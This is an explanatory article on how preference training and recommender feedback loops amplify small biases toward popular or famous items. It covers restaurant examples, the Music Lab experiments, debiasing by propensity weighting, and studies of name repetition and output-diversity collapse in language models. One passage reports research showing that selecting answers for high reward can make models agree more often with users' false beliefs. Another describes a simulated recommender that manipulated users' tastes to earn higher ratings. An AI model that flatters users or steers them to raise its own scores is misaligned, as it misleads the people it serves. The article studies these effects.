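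Fresh answers may not be the only reason the formatting spread further. The repeated version replaced the reference model with the newly tuned model after each round, so the penalty no longer held the assistant close to its starting point. In the idealised formula, each round then multiplies the odds again. At β = 0.1, a 55–45 lean would give 88% after one round, 98% after two and 99.8% after three. The PPO run started with a KL penalty of 0.01, a tenth of the strength used for DPO, which could also have contributed. The experiment therefore shows that training exploits a lean in the reward model, but it doesn't separate the effect of new answers from that of a looser penalty. It also concerns formatting in small models, and nobody has run the equivalent test with famous names.

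### When a lean does not grow

Differences in quality can outweigh a bonus for fame. Suppose fame adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, which is what a 55–45 lean implies, and the obscure restaurant is better by 0.6. At β = 0.1, the assistant recommends the obscure one 98% of the time, compared with 99.8% without the bonus. But if the obscure restaurant is better by only 0.1, the assistant recommends the famous one 73% of the time, up from 27% without the bonus. A small lean therefore does the most damage when answers are nearly equal in quality, as they often are in requests for recommendations.

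Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for a behaviour to become more common. Applied to restaurants, the change in the share of answers that name famous places is

s × (1 − s) × (M_famous − M_obscure) / M_all

Here s is the share in the reference model, and M is the average of exp(R/β) over that model's answers that name famous places (M_famous), obscure places (M_obscure) or either. Training increases the share only if M_famous is larger than M_obscure. It hardly changes the share if the reference model already names famous places almost always or almost never.

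Because M averages an exponential, a few very high scores can determine which kind of answer becomes more common. Suppose half of the reference model's answers name famous places and all score 0.2. The other half name obscure places; nine in ten of these score 0, and one in ten is a superb recommendation that scores 1. The answers naming famous places have the higher average reward (0.2 against 0.1), and at β = 1 their share rises slightly, to 51%. At β = 0.1 the superb recommendations dominate, and the share of answers naming famous places falls to 0.3%. Stronger optimisation (a smaller β) can therefore reduce a lean that weaker optimisation would increase. A reward model that mistakenly gives a few poor answers very high scores can have the same effect.

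Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting answers for high reward makes agreement with users' false beliefs more or less common. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average score, and less common on the others. So the raters' bias on a particular kind of question matters more than their average bias across all questions.

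A strong penalty also keeps a lean from growing. At β = 1, the lean stays the same size if the reference model is even-handed, and above 1 it shrinks. But the penalty weakens good preferences as well as bad ones. At β = 1, an answer that 90% of raters prefer to its rival appears only 90% of the time, even if the rival is plainly worse.

In experiments on tasks with checkable answers, the size of this drawback varies widely. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a KL penalty with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, a penalty of β = 0.3 preserved more variety than rehearsal did, and the model was about as likely to find a correct solution within eight attempts (82.5% against 79.7%). On a mathematical task, the success rate was 20.7% with the same penalty and 81.6% with rehearsal. *Benefits and Pitfalls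 of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly found that a penalty preserves variety if the base model is reasonably capable, but somewhat reduces accuracy on the training tasks.

Stopping early also limits the change. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. According to the paper, without a penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealised training. In the simplest such model, the amount of training has the same effect as 1/β. A 55–45 lean that has grown to 73% reaches 88% after twice as much training and 98% after four times as much.

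Developers who train without a penalty therefore depend on stopping at the right time, but accuracy may peak long after the model's preference for famous names has grown. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias of standard training but cannot eliminate it, because the model is still moving towards a biased target.

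## Popularity feedback loops in recommender systems and in AI training

Preference training can amplify a small bias within a single run. In recommender systems, a bias can also grow from one round of data collection to the next, because the system chooses what people see and then learns from how they respond.

Suppose an app offers two equally good restaurants, and 51 people have clicked on the first and 49 on the second. The app shows each new visitor only the restaurant with more clicks, and half of the visitors click on whatever they see. After another 100 visitors, the first restaurant has 101 clicks and the second still has 49. Nobody preferred the first restaurant, but its lead has grown from two clicks to 52. If the company retrains the app on these clicks, the app will score that restaurant much higher than before.

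In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) survey more than 180 papers on bias in these systems. They describe a loop in which users produce data, a model learns from it, and the model's recommendations affect what users do next. They say a system has popularity bias if it recommends popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. By that definition, an app that recommends restaurants in proportion to past clicks has no popularity bias, even if some restaurants got more clicks because the app showed them more often.

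### Skewed data, exposure and conformity

In most catalogues, a few items receive most of the clicks. This skew may partly reflect real differences in quality or taste. But popular items also supply most of the training examples, and Chen and colleagues report that models trained on such data usually score popular items too high.

Exposure bias arises because people can click only on what they see. A missing click may mean that someone disliked an item or that they never saw it, and systems that learn from clicks often treat both cases as dislike. In the example, none of the 100 new visitors clicked on the second restaurant because none of them saw it.

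Conformity bias affects how people judge the things they do see. Someone who finds a restaurant mediocre may give it four stars because everyone else did. Showing obscure restaurants more often would reduce only exposure bias, and hiding other people's ratings would reduce only conformity bias.

People also choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey by Marlin and others in which users rated some items picked at random and others they had chosen themselves. Users tended to choose items they liked, and were more likely to rate especially good or bad ones.

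### The Music Lab experiment

It is hard to tell how much of a hit's success comes from quality, because nobody can rerun history to see whether it would succeed again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close to doing this with a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

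About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed the most downloaded songs first.

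The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has an equal share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives these figures for the worlds with visible download counts.

| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |
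| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

In both experiments, song popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts (whose Gini coefficient was 0.19 in the second experiment). The first experiment shows that download counts can attract listeners even when popular songs aren't placed more prominently on the screen. The second combined the effects of the counts and the song order.

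Different songs did well in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Success varied about 50% more between worlds when the songs were sorted by downloads. In their 2006 paper, Salganik and colleagues attributed this increase to stronger social influence, but Salganik and Watts later noted that it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

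The download counts seem to have influenced downloads mainly by changing which songs people played. In the second experiment, people who saw the counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, compared with 38% for people who did not. If conformity had strongly changed their opinion of the music, the gap would probably have been larger. A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, found a wider gap, with rates of 19% and 14%. Part of either gap could also have arisen because the popular songs were better.

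Participants in the third experiment who saw counts played an average of 7.2 songs, compared with 3.5 for those in the second, and success seemed to vary less between worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect that this extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed.

Popularity that starts by luck does not always last. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover if enough people ignore the crowd and choose on merit. Their choices give others a reason to switch, so the better option can rise from a small minority to the lead. False popularity information makes this recovery harder. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with an artificial music market, distorted popularity information weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs in total.

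### Retraining on the system's own results

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders that learn from user data, whereas Music Lab had no model that learned from the downloads. Each simulated community had 100 users, and new items arrived at every step. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it first trained after ten steps and then retrained at each of the next 90 on all the data so far.

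The simulated users knew fairly well what they would enjoy, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to them about 6.3 times as much.

The researchers compared how much similar users' choices overlapped with how much they would have overlapped under ideal recommendations. With a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made users' choices more alike than their tastes justified, with no matching gain in enjoyment. Recommending the most popular items made choices across the whole population most uniform. Users who enjoyed their items less than they would have under ideal recommendations tended to be those whose choices overlapped most with a similar user's.

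How fast such a loop runs depends on how much new data enters it. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, derive a simple formula for one round:

rise in the average popularity of the data = K × θ / (D + K)

D is the number of existing ratings, K is the number of new ones, and θ is how much more popular the recommended items are than the average item in the data. If 60,000 new ratings are added to a million old ones, the average popularity moves about 6% of the way towards that of the recommended items. If there are as many new ratings as old ones, it moves halfway.

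Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendations with three methods, starting from about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. All three methods recommended increasingly popular films. Women had supplied only a quarter of the original ratings, and their profiles drifted further from their original tastes than men's did. However, the simulated users accepted films based on their position in the recommendation list, so they could not slow the loop by rejecting films that did not suit them, as real users probably would to some extent.

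### Giving more weight to what people rarely see

Researchers can correct for uneven exposure with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each observation by its propensity, the probability of observing it, so that rare observations count more. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) applies this method to ratings.

Suppose 600 of an app's 1,000 users would like a famous restaurant, and 600 would like an obscure one. The app shows each user the famous restaurant with 80% probability and the obscure one with 5% probability, and everyone who sees a restaurant they like clicks on it. On average, the famous restaurant gets 480 clicks and the obscure one gets 30. Dividing each restaurant's clicks by its probability of being shown gives 480 / 0.8 = 600 and 30 / 0.05 = 600, so this weighting recovers the number of users who would like each restaurant.

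The estimate for the obscure restaurant is much less reliable, because each of its clicks counts as 20. Its weighted total would typically miss 600 by about 107 by chance, compared with about 12 for the famous restaurant. If the app showed the obscure restaurant with a probability of 0.1%, each click would count as 1,000. The estimate would then be zero about 55% of the time and at least 1,000 otherwise. If the app never showed the restaurant, there would be no clicks to weight.

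Limiting the weights can reduce this variance. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) does this by setting a minimum propensity. If the app treats every propensity below 10% as 10%, the typical error for the obscure restaurant falls by half, but so does its average estimate, to 300, which brings back some of the bias against obscure places. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) describes a version of the correction that rescales the weights, which often reduces variance but adds a small bias.

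The method also needs the right propensities. A company knows these if its own system decides at random what to show, but the company has to estimate them when users search for things themselves. Weighting for exposure does not remove conformity either, because a click made to follow the crowd still counts as a sign of liking. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, weighting increased users' enjoyment and made their choices less alike under repeated training.

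### When exposure changes people's tastes

These methods assume that each person has a fixed taste that the data record imperfectly. If people come to like what they see often, as in the mere-exposure experiments, the recommender also changes the taste it is trying to measure. Curmei and colleagues represent this with a list of numbers for a person's tastes and another for each item's features. Whenever the system shows an item, the person's taste moves a fixed fraction γ of the way towards it:

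new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

If someone starts with no interest in sports (0), every recommended item is about sports (1), and γ is 0.1, their interest reaches 0.65 after ten recommendations. In the simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating eventually drew the user's taste to a single item. Random recommendations kept the user's taste moving around the middle of the range.

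Standard performance measures can miss this effect. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender that kept pushing users' tastes in the direction they were already moving. Through this manipulation, it achieved higher ratings and recommended a wider variety of items than the method that is optimal for fixed tastes. The researchers did not fit the model to real users, so the simulations show only what would happen if tastes worked as the model assumes.

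Sguerra and colleagues object that the equation makes people lose old tastes as they gain new ones, although someone can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. The equation also leaves out boredom. In their model, playing a song brings only that song closer to the listener, and the effect fades with time. They designed the model to reproduce the rise and fall of interest they had seen among Deezer's users.

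If exposure changes people's tastes, inverse propensity weighting cannot recover what they would have liked without that exposure. For example, everyone who sees a famous restaurant may have come to sincerely prefer it.

### Language models as recommenders

A language model can recommend films without learning from anyone's clicks because its training text discusses films. In a 2024 experiment, *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* compared four such models with conventional recommenders. The researchers gave each language model a list of films a user had watched and asked for ten more.

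They measured popularity bias by the log popularity difference, which is the average logarithm of the recommended items' popularity minus the same average for the items the user chose in the past. Suppose a user has visited restaurants with 100, 200 and 400 reviews, and an app recommends three with 400, 800 and 1,600. The difference is log 4, or about 1.39, so the recommended restaurants are typically four times as popular as the ones the user has visited. A difference of zero means that the recommendations are typically as popular as the user's past choices.

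Logarithms keep one very popular item from dominating the result. If the third recommended restaurant had 16,000 reviews instead of 1,600, the measure would rise from 1.39 to 2.15, while the percentage by which the average number of reviews exceeds the user's usual average would rise from 300% to almost 2,400%.

The table gives results for films, with popularity measured by the number of ratings. The hit rate is how often the ten suggestions included a film that the researchers held back from the user's history.

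| Recommender | Log popularity difference | Popularity relative to the user's past films | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 4.3 times | 1% |
| Films similar to those watched | 0.96 | 2.6 times | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times | 7% |
| Films watched by similar users | 0.63 | 1.9 times | 41% |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 1.5 times | 8% |
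| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.5 times | 5% |
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.02 times | 0.1% |

Three of the four language models showed less popularity bias than any conventional recommender except random choice, but all four were much less accurate than the two methods based on similarity. Inaccuracy can make a recommender look less biased. For example, if the method based on similar users replaced a tenth of its suggestions with random films, its popularity difference would fall from 0.63 to about 0.17, but its recommendations would be worse and no fairer.

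The accuracy comparison probably favours the conventional methods too. They used all users' ratings, while the language models were given only one person's history. The ratings also came from MovieLens, a website that recommends films by comparing users' ratings. Chaney and colleagues warn that methods similar to the website's own will tend to do well on its data, because its recommendations influenced what people watched.

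When the researchers asked GPT-4 for niche films, its popularity difference fell to −0.97, meaning the films it recommended were well below users' usual level of popularity, and its hit rate dropped from 8% to 0.5%. Asking it to match each user's usual level lowered the difference only from 0.39 to 0.34 and the hit rate to 6.5%. These drops in hit rate may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the test could not count a good niche film as a hit if it was missing from the MovieLens catalogue.

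The size of a measured popularity bias also depends on the baseline. GPT-4's suggestions were about 1.5 times as popular as the films a user had already watched, but about 80 times as popular as a random film in the catalogue. Ibrahim and Zaki's study of restaurant recommendations used the second kind of baseline, so its larger ratios do not mean that newer models are more biased than GPT-4 was.

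Matching suggestions to individual tastes remained difficult for later models. Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, tested dozens of models on more than 38,000 questions about films and products. The best models inferred the brand or director a user would choose next with 78% accuracy. But when they had to match users with items based on patterns in many people's behaviour, their first choice was right only 13% of the time. A model that cannot tell what a user would like may fall back on famous items, but Hu did not measure popularity bias.

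### Does preference training create the same loop?

Preference data can also suffer from exposure bias, because raters see only the answers that a model writes. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers collect new comparisons from the current best model, train a new reward model on them, and then retrain the assistant. Most of their own comparisons, however, came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

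As a model increasingly favours famous restaurants, raters get fewer chances to correct it. Suppose each comparison shows two answers drawn at random from the current model. If 10% of its answers name an obscure restaurant and the rest name a famous one, about 1,800 of every 10,000 pairs will set an obscure restaurant against a famous one. If training reduces the obscure share to 2%, there will be about 392 such pairs, and at 0.5% only about 100.

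Unlike missing clicks, missing comparisons do not count against an answer, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends on how often an answer wins when raters see it. If raters choose the famous restaurant 55% of the time, the expected result is 55% whether they see 1,800 such pairs or 100. But the margin of error is about two percentage points with 1,800 pairs and about ten with 100, so with fewer comparisons, a reward model that wrongly gives obscure restaurants low scores may go uncorrected.

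Developers can keep repeated rounds of training from compounding the assistant's bias by starting each round from the same model and training it on all the comparisons collected so far.

To apply inverse propensity weighting to this problem, developers would have to group answers, for example by the restaurant they name, and estimate how often each group appears. They can calculate the exact probability of any single answer their model writes, but these probabilities would be too small to give useful weights. If the tokens of a 200-token answer have a typical probability of one half, the probability of the whole answer is less than one in 10^60.

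The loop is closer to a recommender's when a company trains directly on answers that users liked. Suppose an assistant names a famous and an obscure restaurant equally often, and users approve of 55% of the answers with the famous name and 45% of those with the obscure one. If the company trains each new version to imitate the approved answers, the famous restaurant's share rises to 55% after one round, 73% after five and 88% after ten. If users liked both equally, any initial imbalance would on average stay the same.

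Users also decide which answers to rate and whether to keep using the assistant. If people who dislike its mainstream suggestions leave, as they may, more of the later ratings would come from people who like those suggestions. This would resemble the drift towards the majority in Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, although the simulated users changed what they consumed and did not leave.

The analogy with recommender systems is weakest for preference data that a company collects once, from raters who cannot see one another's choices. These raters resemble the Music Lab participants who saw no download counts. They may still know a restaurant's reputation from guidebooks or reviews, but one rater's choice does not affect the next rater's, and a fixed set of comparisons stays the same when the assistant changes.

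A slower loop could run outside training. Assistants that recommend famous restaurants send them more customers, who write more reviews. Those reviews could enter the training text of later models and make the same restaurants more familiar to future raters. None of these experiments or simulations tested that loop.

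## Skewed behaviour in finished models, and which training stage causes it

Developers turn a base model into a finished assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, then preference training, and often reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If the assistant keeps recommending the same restaurants, the cause could be any of these stages or the base model itself. Finding out which one requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage, but few companies release them. Most measurements of skewed behaviour therefore come from finished models only.

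### Recurring names in fiction

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. They used prompts as plain as "Write a story". More than half of the stories featured a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Mara and Elara and the jobs clockmaker and librarian.

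A larger study found similar repetition with more varied requests. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages, each built around five given pictures or words. A model's most common name went to between 21 and 23% of its characters on average, and asking for less clichéd names did not help. The researchers measured repetition by the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name i belongs to c_i of N characters, that chance is

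sum over all names of c_i × (c_i − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

It averaged 7.3%, which is what a model would produce if it drew its names evenly from a list of about 14.

These names are neither famous nor common. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, but only 2.7 times per million in contemporary English novels and 4.0 times in fiction from the web. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the five most frequent generated names in each language with the five most popular in a national or city register. The two lists shared no names in English, Spanish or German. In French, Leo topped both lists, but 16.6% of characters had the name, compared with 0.7% of newborns. Raters who preferred familiar names would have favoured the ones in the registers, so that preference is a poor explanation for how often "Elias" appears.

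When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, the models settled on new ones, so the repetition does not depend on particular names either. One version of Google's Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times. Across the models, the share of English characters whose first name appears in American records fell from 52% to 20%. The models seem to have a general tendency to settle on a few choices, and the particular choices may be partly an accident of training.

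Neither study matched stories for quality, though a lighthouse keeper called Elias seems unlikely to make a better story than one called Martin. In a small blind test, three readers, one of them an author of the study, compared ordinary stories with stories in which a program had varied the names. They found the varied names more natural in six comparisons and the ordinary names more natural in two, with four ties. Twelve comparisons are too few to show a preference, but they give no sign that readers like repeated names.

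Hamilton and Mimno also searched for the 11 words in the training data of the Allen Institute's model, OLMo 3. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for the final reinforcement learning. This rise does not establish that preference training caused the skew, because the researchers counted only the chosen story in each preference pair. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not have trained the model to write about them more. The researchers leave the cause open, but suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and so leave harmless lighthouse stories.

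### Credit for inventions

Fame has a clearer effect when models discuss who invented something. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, and recorded which rival claimants each of the 75,896 answers named. Internationally famous claimants, such as Alexander Graham Bell and Guglielmo Marconi, appeared in 98 to 100% of answers in every language. Alexander Popov, whom Russians credit with inventing the radio, appeared in 85% of answers to questions in Russian, 37 percentage points more than in other languages. The rate for Bi Sheng, the Chinese printer who used movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, was 19 points higher when the question was in Chinese.

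Asking in the language associated with a claimant multiplied the odds that the answer named that claimant by 1.8, after adjusting for answer length, the claimant's prominence and how much his home country commemorates him. However, only 4.6% of answers went beyond naming claimants to present one person as the undisputed inventor.

This comparison can't control for the quality of the answers, because historians disagree about which one is right, and Marconi may deserve more of the credit than Popov. Comparing languages avoids part of this problem, since Popov's merits are the same whichever language a user writes in and so can't explain the 37-point difference. Guey and colleagues suggest that models may reproduce how often names and inventions occur together in each language's texts, which would mean the cause is in the base model. But they tested only finished models, and preference data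 can also differ between languages.

### Popularity in the training text

If base models absorb fame from text, their judgments should follow how often a name appears in that text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could check this in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* because the training text of OLMo 3 is public. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens and counted how often each of thousands of people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared, including under unambiguous alternative names. From each of the five types they kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent, 2,000 entities in all.

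They then asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, three times per pair, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each model's answers into a ranking. The rankings had an average rank correlation with the entities' frequency in the training text of 0.795 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.737 for the seven-billion-parameter model. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.755 with the same frequencies.

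Keeping only the rarest and most frequent entities probably makes these figures higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of names. A model that could tell the rare half from the frequent half, but ordered the entities within each half at random, would still reach 0.75. The larger model's correlation was 0.31 among rare entities and 0.51 among frequent ones. It apparently ranks Paris above a village quite reliably, but is much less reliable at ranking two villages.

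Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow real-world popularity. Their correlations don't settle this, because all of them are with frequency in the text, and the conclusion also requires the correlation between the models' judgments and page views.

It matters more for bias that the researchers asked the models which entity was more popular, not which was better. Popularity is a question of fact, and how often an entity appears in a huge body of text is good evidence of it. A model can correctly identify a restaurant as famous and still recommend another one. Both models had also been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Without the same test on their base model, nobody can say whether those stages strengthened, weakened or didn't change the link between frequency and the models' answers. The result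 does show that finished models contain usable information about fame, which a bias towards famous names would require.

### When the famous answer is wrong

One way to test for such a bias is to ask questions whose famous option is wrong. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) does this with PopMCQ, a benchmark built from 12,210 questions with known answers. In one question, the right answer is Marie de' Medici, but the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois. The options are not matched for quality, since only one is correct, but choosing a famous wrong answer over the right one is clearly a mistake.

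GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers scored their popularity by Wikipedia page views. They made several four-option versions of each question. The baseline version uses three wrong answers picked at random. In the "popular trap" version, all three are more popular than the right answer. In the reversed version, all three are less popular. When there were too few such answers, the researchers reused the baseline version. The table shows accuracy on 874 questions that require several steps of reasoning.

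| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The trap did not make the four open models less accurate, and Gemma was more accurate with it. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous names with little connection to the question may be easier to rule out than the random alternatives. The two commercial models from 2025, however, lost six or seven points. This is the study's best evidence that fame can lead a model to a wrong answer, but the developers of those two models have not released the earlier checkpoints that would show when the tendency arose.

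The study's only comparison between training stages is of Mistral-7B and Zephyr, a model that researchers made from it by supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In the trap, both models had a correlation of −0.87 between answering correctly and the popularity of the option they chose. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that preference training does not help. The same reasoning implies that it does not worsen popularity bias either, which would largely rule it out as a cause.

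But the trap produces a strong negative correlation almost automatically. A correct choice is always the least popular of the four options, and a wrong choice is always a more popular one. Suppose, to simplify, that every correct option in the whole test is less popular than every wrong one, with no ties. A model with accuracy p then gets a correlation of

−√(3 × p × (1 − p))

whether or not it likes famous names. Random guessing gives −0.75, and a model that is right half the time gets −0.87. Three generations of Llama models also scored −0.87, so it is no surprise that Mistral and Zephyr did. The study also lists version 0.3 of Mistral-7B, while Zephyr descends from version 0.1.

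The same problem affects a follow-up test in which models first answered the questions without seeing any options. In the trap, five models then missed 48% of the questions they had just answered correctly, and 99.8% of those errors went to a more popular option, the only kind of wrong option in the trap. About 29% of all errors in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reversed version. However, the four open models in the table were about as accurate in the trap as in the reversed version, or slightly more accurate, so at least as many answers must have been wrong in the reversed version and right in the trap.

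Popularity seems to influence which wrong answer a model gives. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most popular options 66% of the time in the trap. If it had spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, that share would have been 46%. GPT-4o rated popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible, but the link was weak. Running this calculation on Zephyr and its true parent would test the effect of preference training better than the correlation does.

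### Correcting for popularity at the time of answering

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction called PopDebias, which leaves the model itself unchanged. It treats the probability that a model gives an option as a belief about the truth multiplied by a pull towards fame, and tries to divide out the pull. From features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its favourite option, it estimates the strength of the pull, b. It fits this estimate beforehand on a small set of questions with known answers. It then multiplies each option's probability by

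1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most popular option)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A final step moves all the probabilities towards equality, which makes the model less confident but never changes the order of the options.

In the researchers' worked example, a model gives four options probabilities of 40, 25, 20 and 15%, and the third option is correct. Their popularity scores are 0.92, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.40, and b is 0.73. The first option keeps about 27% of its weight and the third keeps 72%. After rescaling, the third option has the highest probability, at 30%, and the first drops to 22%.

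In the popular trap, the correction raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 67.0% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.0% to 76.1%. These gains are hard to interpret because the correction uses the same popularity scores the researchers used to build the trap. A rule that always picked the least popular option would score 100% there. Accuracy in the reversed version rose by about two points on average across eight models, which is more reassuring because an indiscriminate penalty on famous options would have lowered it. Warning the models that popular options might be wrong, or asking them to reason step by step, added at most four points in the trap. The correction needs a short list of options, a popularity score for each and access to the model's probabilities, so it would not apply directly to an open-ended request for a restaurant recommendation.

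### Following models from stage to stage

Studies that test checkpoints can compare the training stages directly. The three below measured how varied or predictable a model's output became, not whether it preferred famous names.

In the broadest study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested social questions. They measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. OLMo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, but on different data.

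*Is the Judge Its Twin?* measured how predictable OLMo-2's and Zephyr's stories were at each training stage. It scored each family's stories with the other family's base model, so that no model scored its own text. A falling score means the writing became easier for an unrelated model to predict.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models 200 questions about common misconceptions, ten times each. Liu then grouped the answers to each question whose spelling was similar enough, so ten groups would mean ten different answers. The study followed two model families, Zephyr and Tulu 3.

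| Model | Measure | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | Variety of meaning, as a share of the base model's | −62 points | −4 points |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Variety of meaning, as a share of the base model's | −38 points | −23 points |
| OLMo-2 | Surprise per token, as a share of the base model's | −9.2 points | +2.2 points |
| Zephyr | Surprise per token, as a share of the base model's | −24.9 points | +0.9 points |
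| Zephyr | Distinct answers out of ten | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| Tulu 3 | Distinct answers out of ten | −0.45 | +0.29 |

The last figure for Tulu 3 also includes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because Liu did not test a checkpoint between the two stages.

Liu names DPO as the main cause of the narrowing in Zephyr, but the table does not support this. The claim rests on the number of questions where all ten answers fell into a single group, which was zero for the base model, three after supervised fine-tuning and eight after DPO. Even if the three were among the eight, only five questions would have changed between the last two stages, and five changes would all go the same way by chance about one time in 16. The average number of distinct answers, which covers all 200 questions, fell by the same amount at both stages.

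### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Zephyr's writing became no more predictable to an outside model during DPO, yet its answers to Liu's questions became less varied. These results are compatible, because a model can write ten predictable stories that differ from one another, or the same unusual story ten times. Karouzos and colleagues also found that two measures of variety in creative writing gave opposite results. From the base model to the Think version, the variety of word sequences in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure based on spelling, like Liu's, can miss a loss of variety in meaning.

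The choice of scoring model matters too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also compared how predictable each story was to a family's fully trained model and to its base model. By this measure, writing kept moving towards the family's own style during DPO, which accounted for 45% of the shift in OLMo-2 and 33% in Zephyr. Some of this shift is unavoidable, since a trained model easily predicts text that resembles its own. But preference training may well teach a model habits that an unrelated base model would not score as typical.

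The studies also sampled their answers differently. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours a model's most probable words, while the other two used 1.0. The answers in Liu's study were short, and short answers overlap more easily. In a test with another model, Qwen3-14B, raising the answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%.

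The training data probably matter most. The examples for OLMo 3 Think came from only two other models, and supervised fine-tuning on them removed most of the variety, leaving little for DPO to remove. Developers made the Instruct version by training the Think model again on examples from more sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. DPO then had more to remove and cut variety by 23 points. A training stage can therefore appear to have little effect only because an earlier stage has already removed most of the variety.

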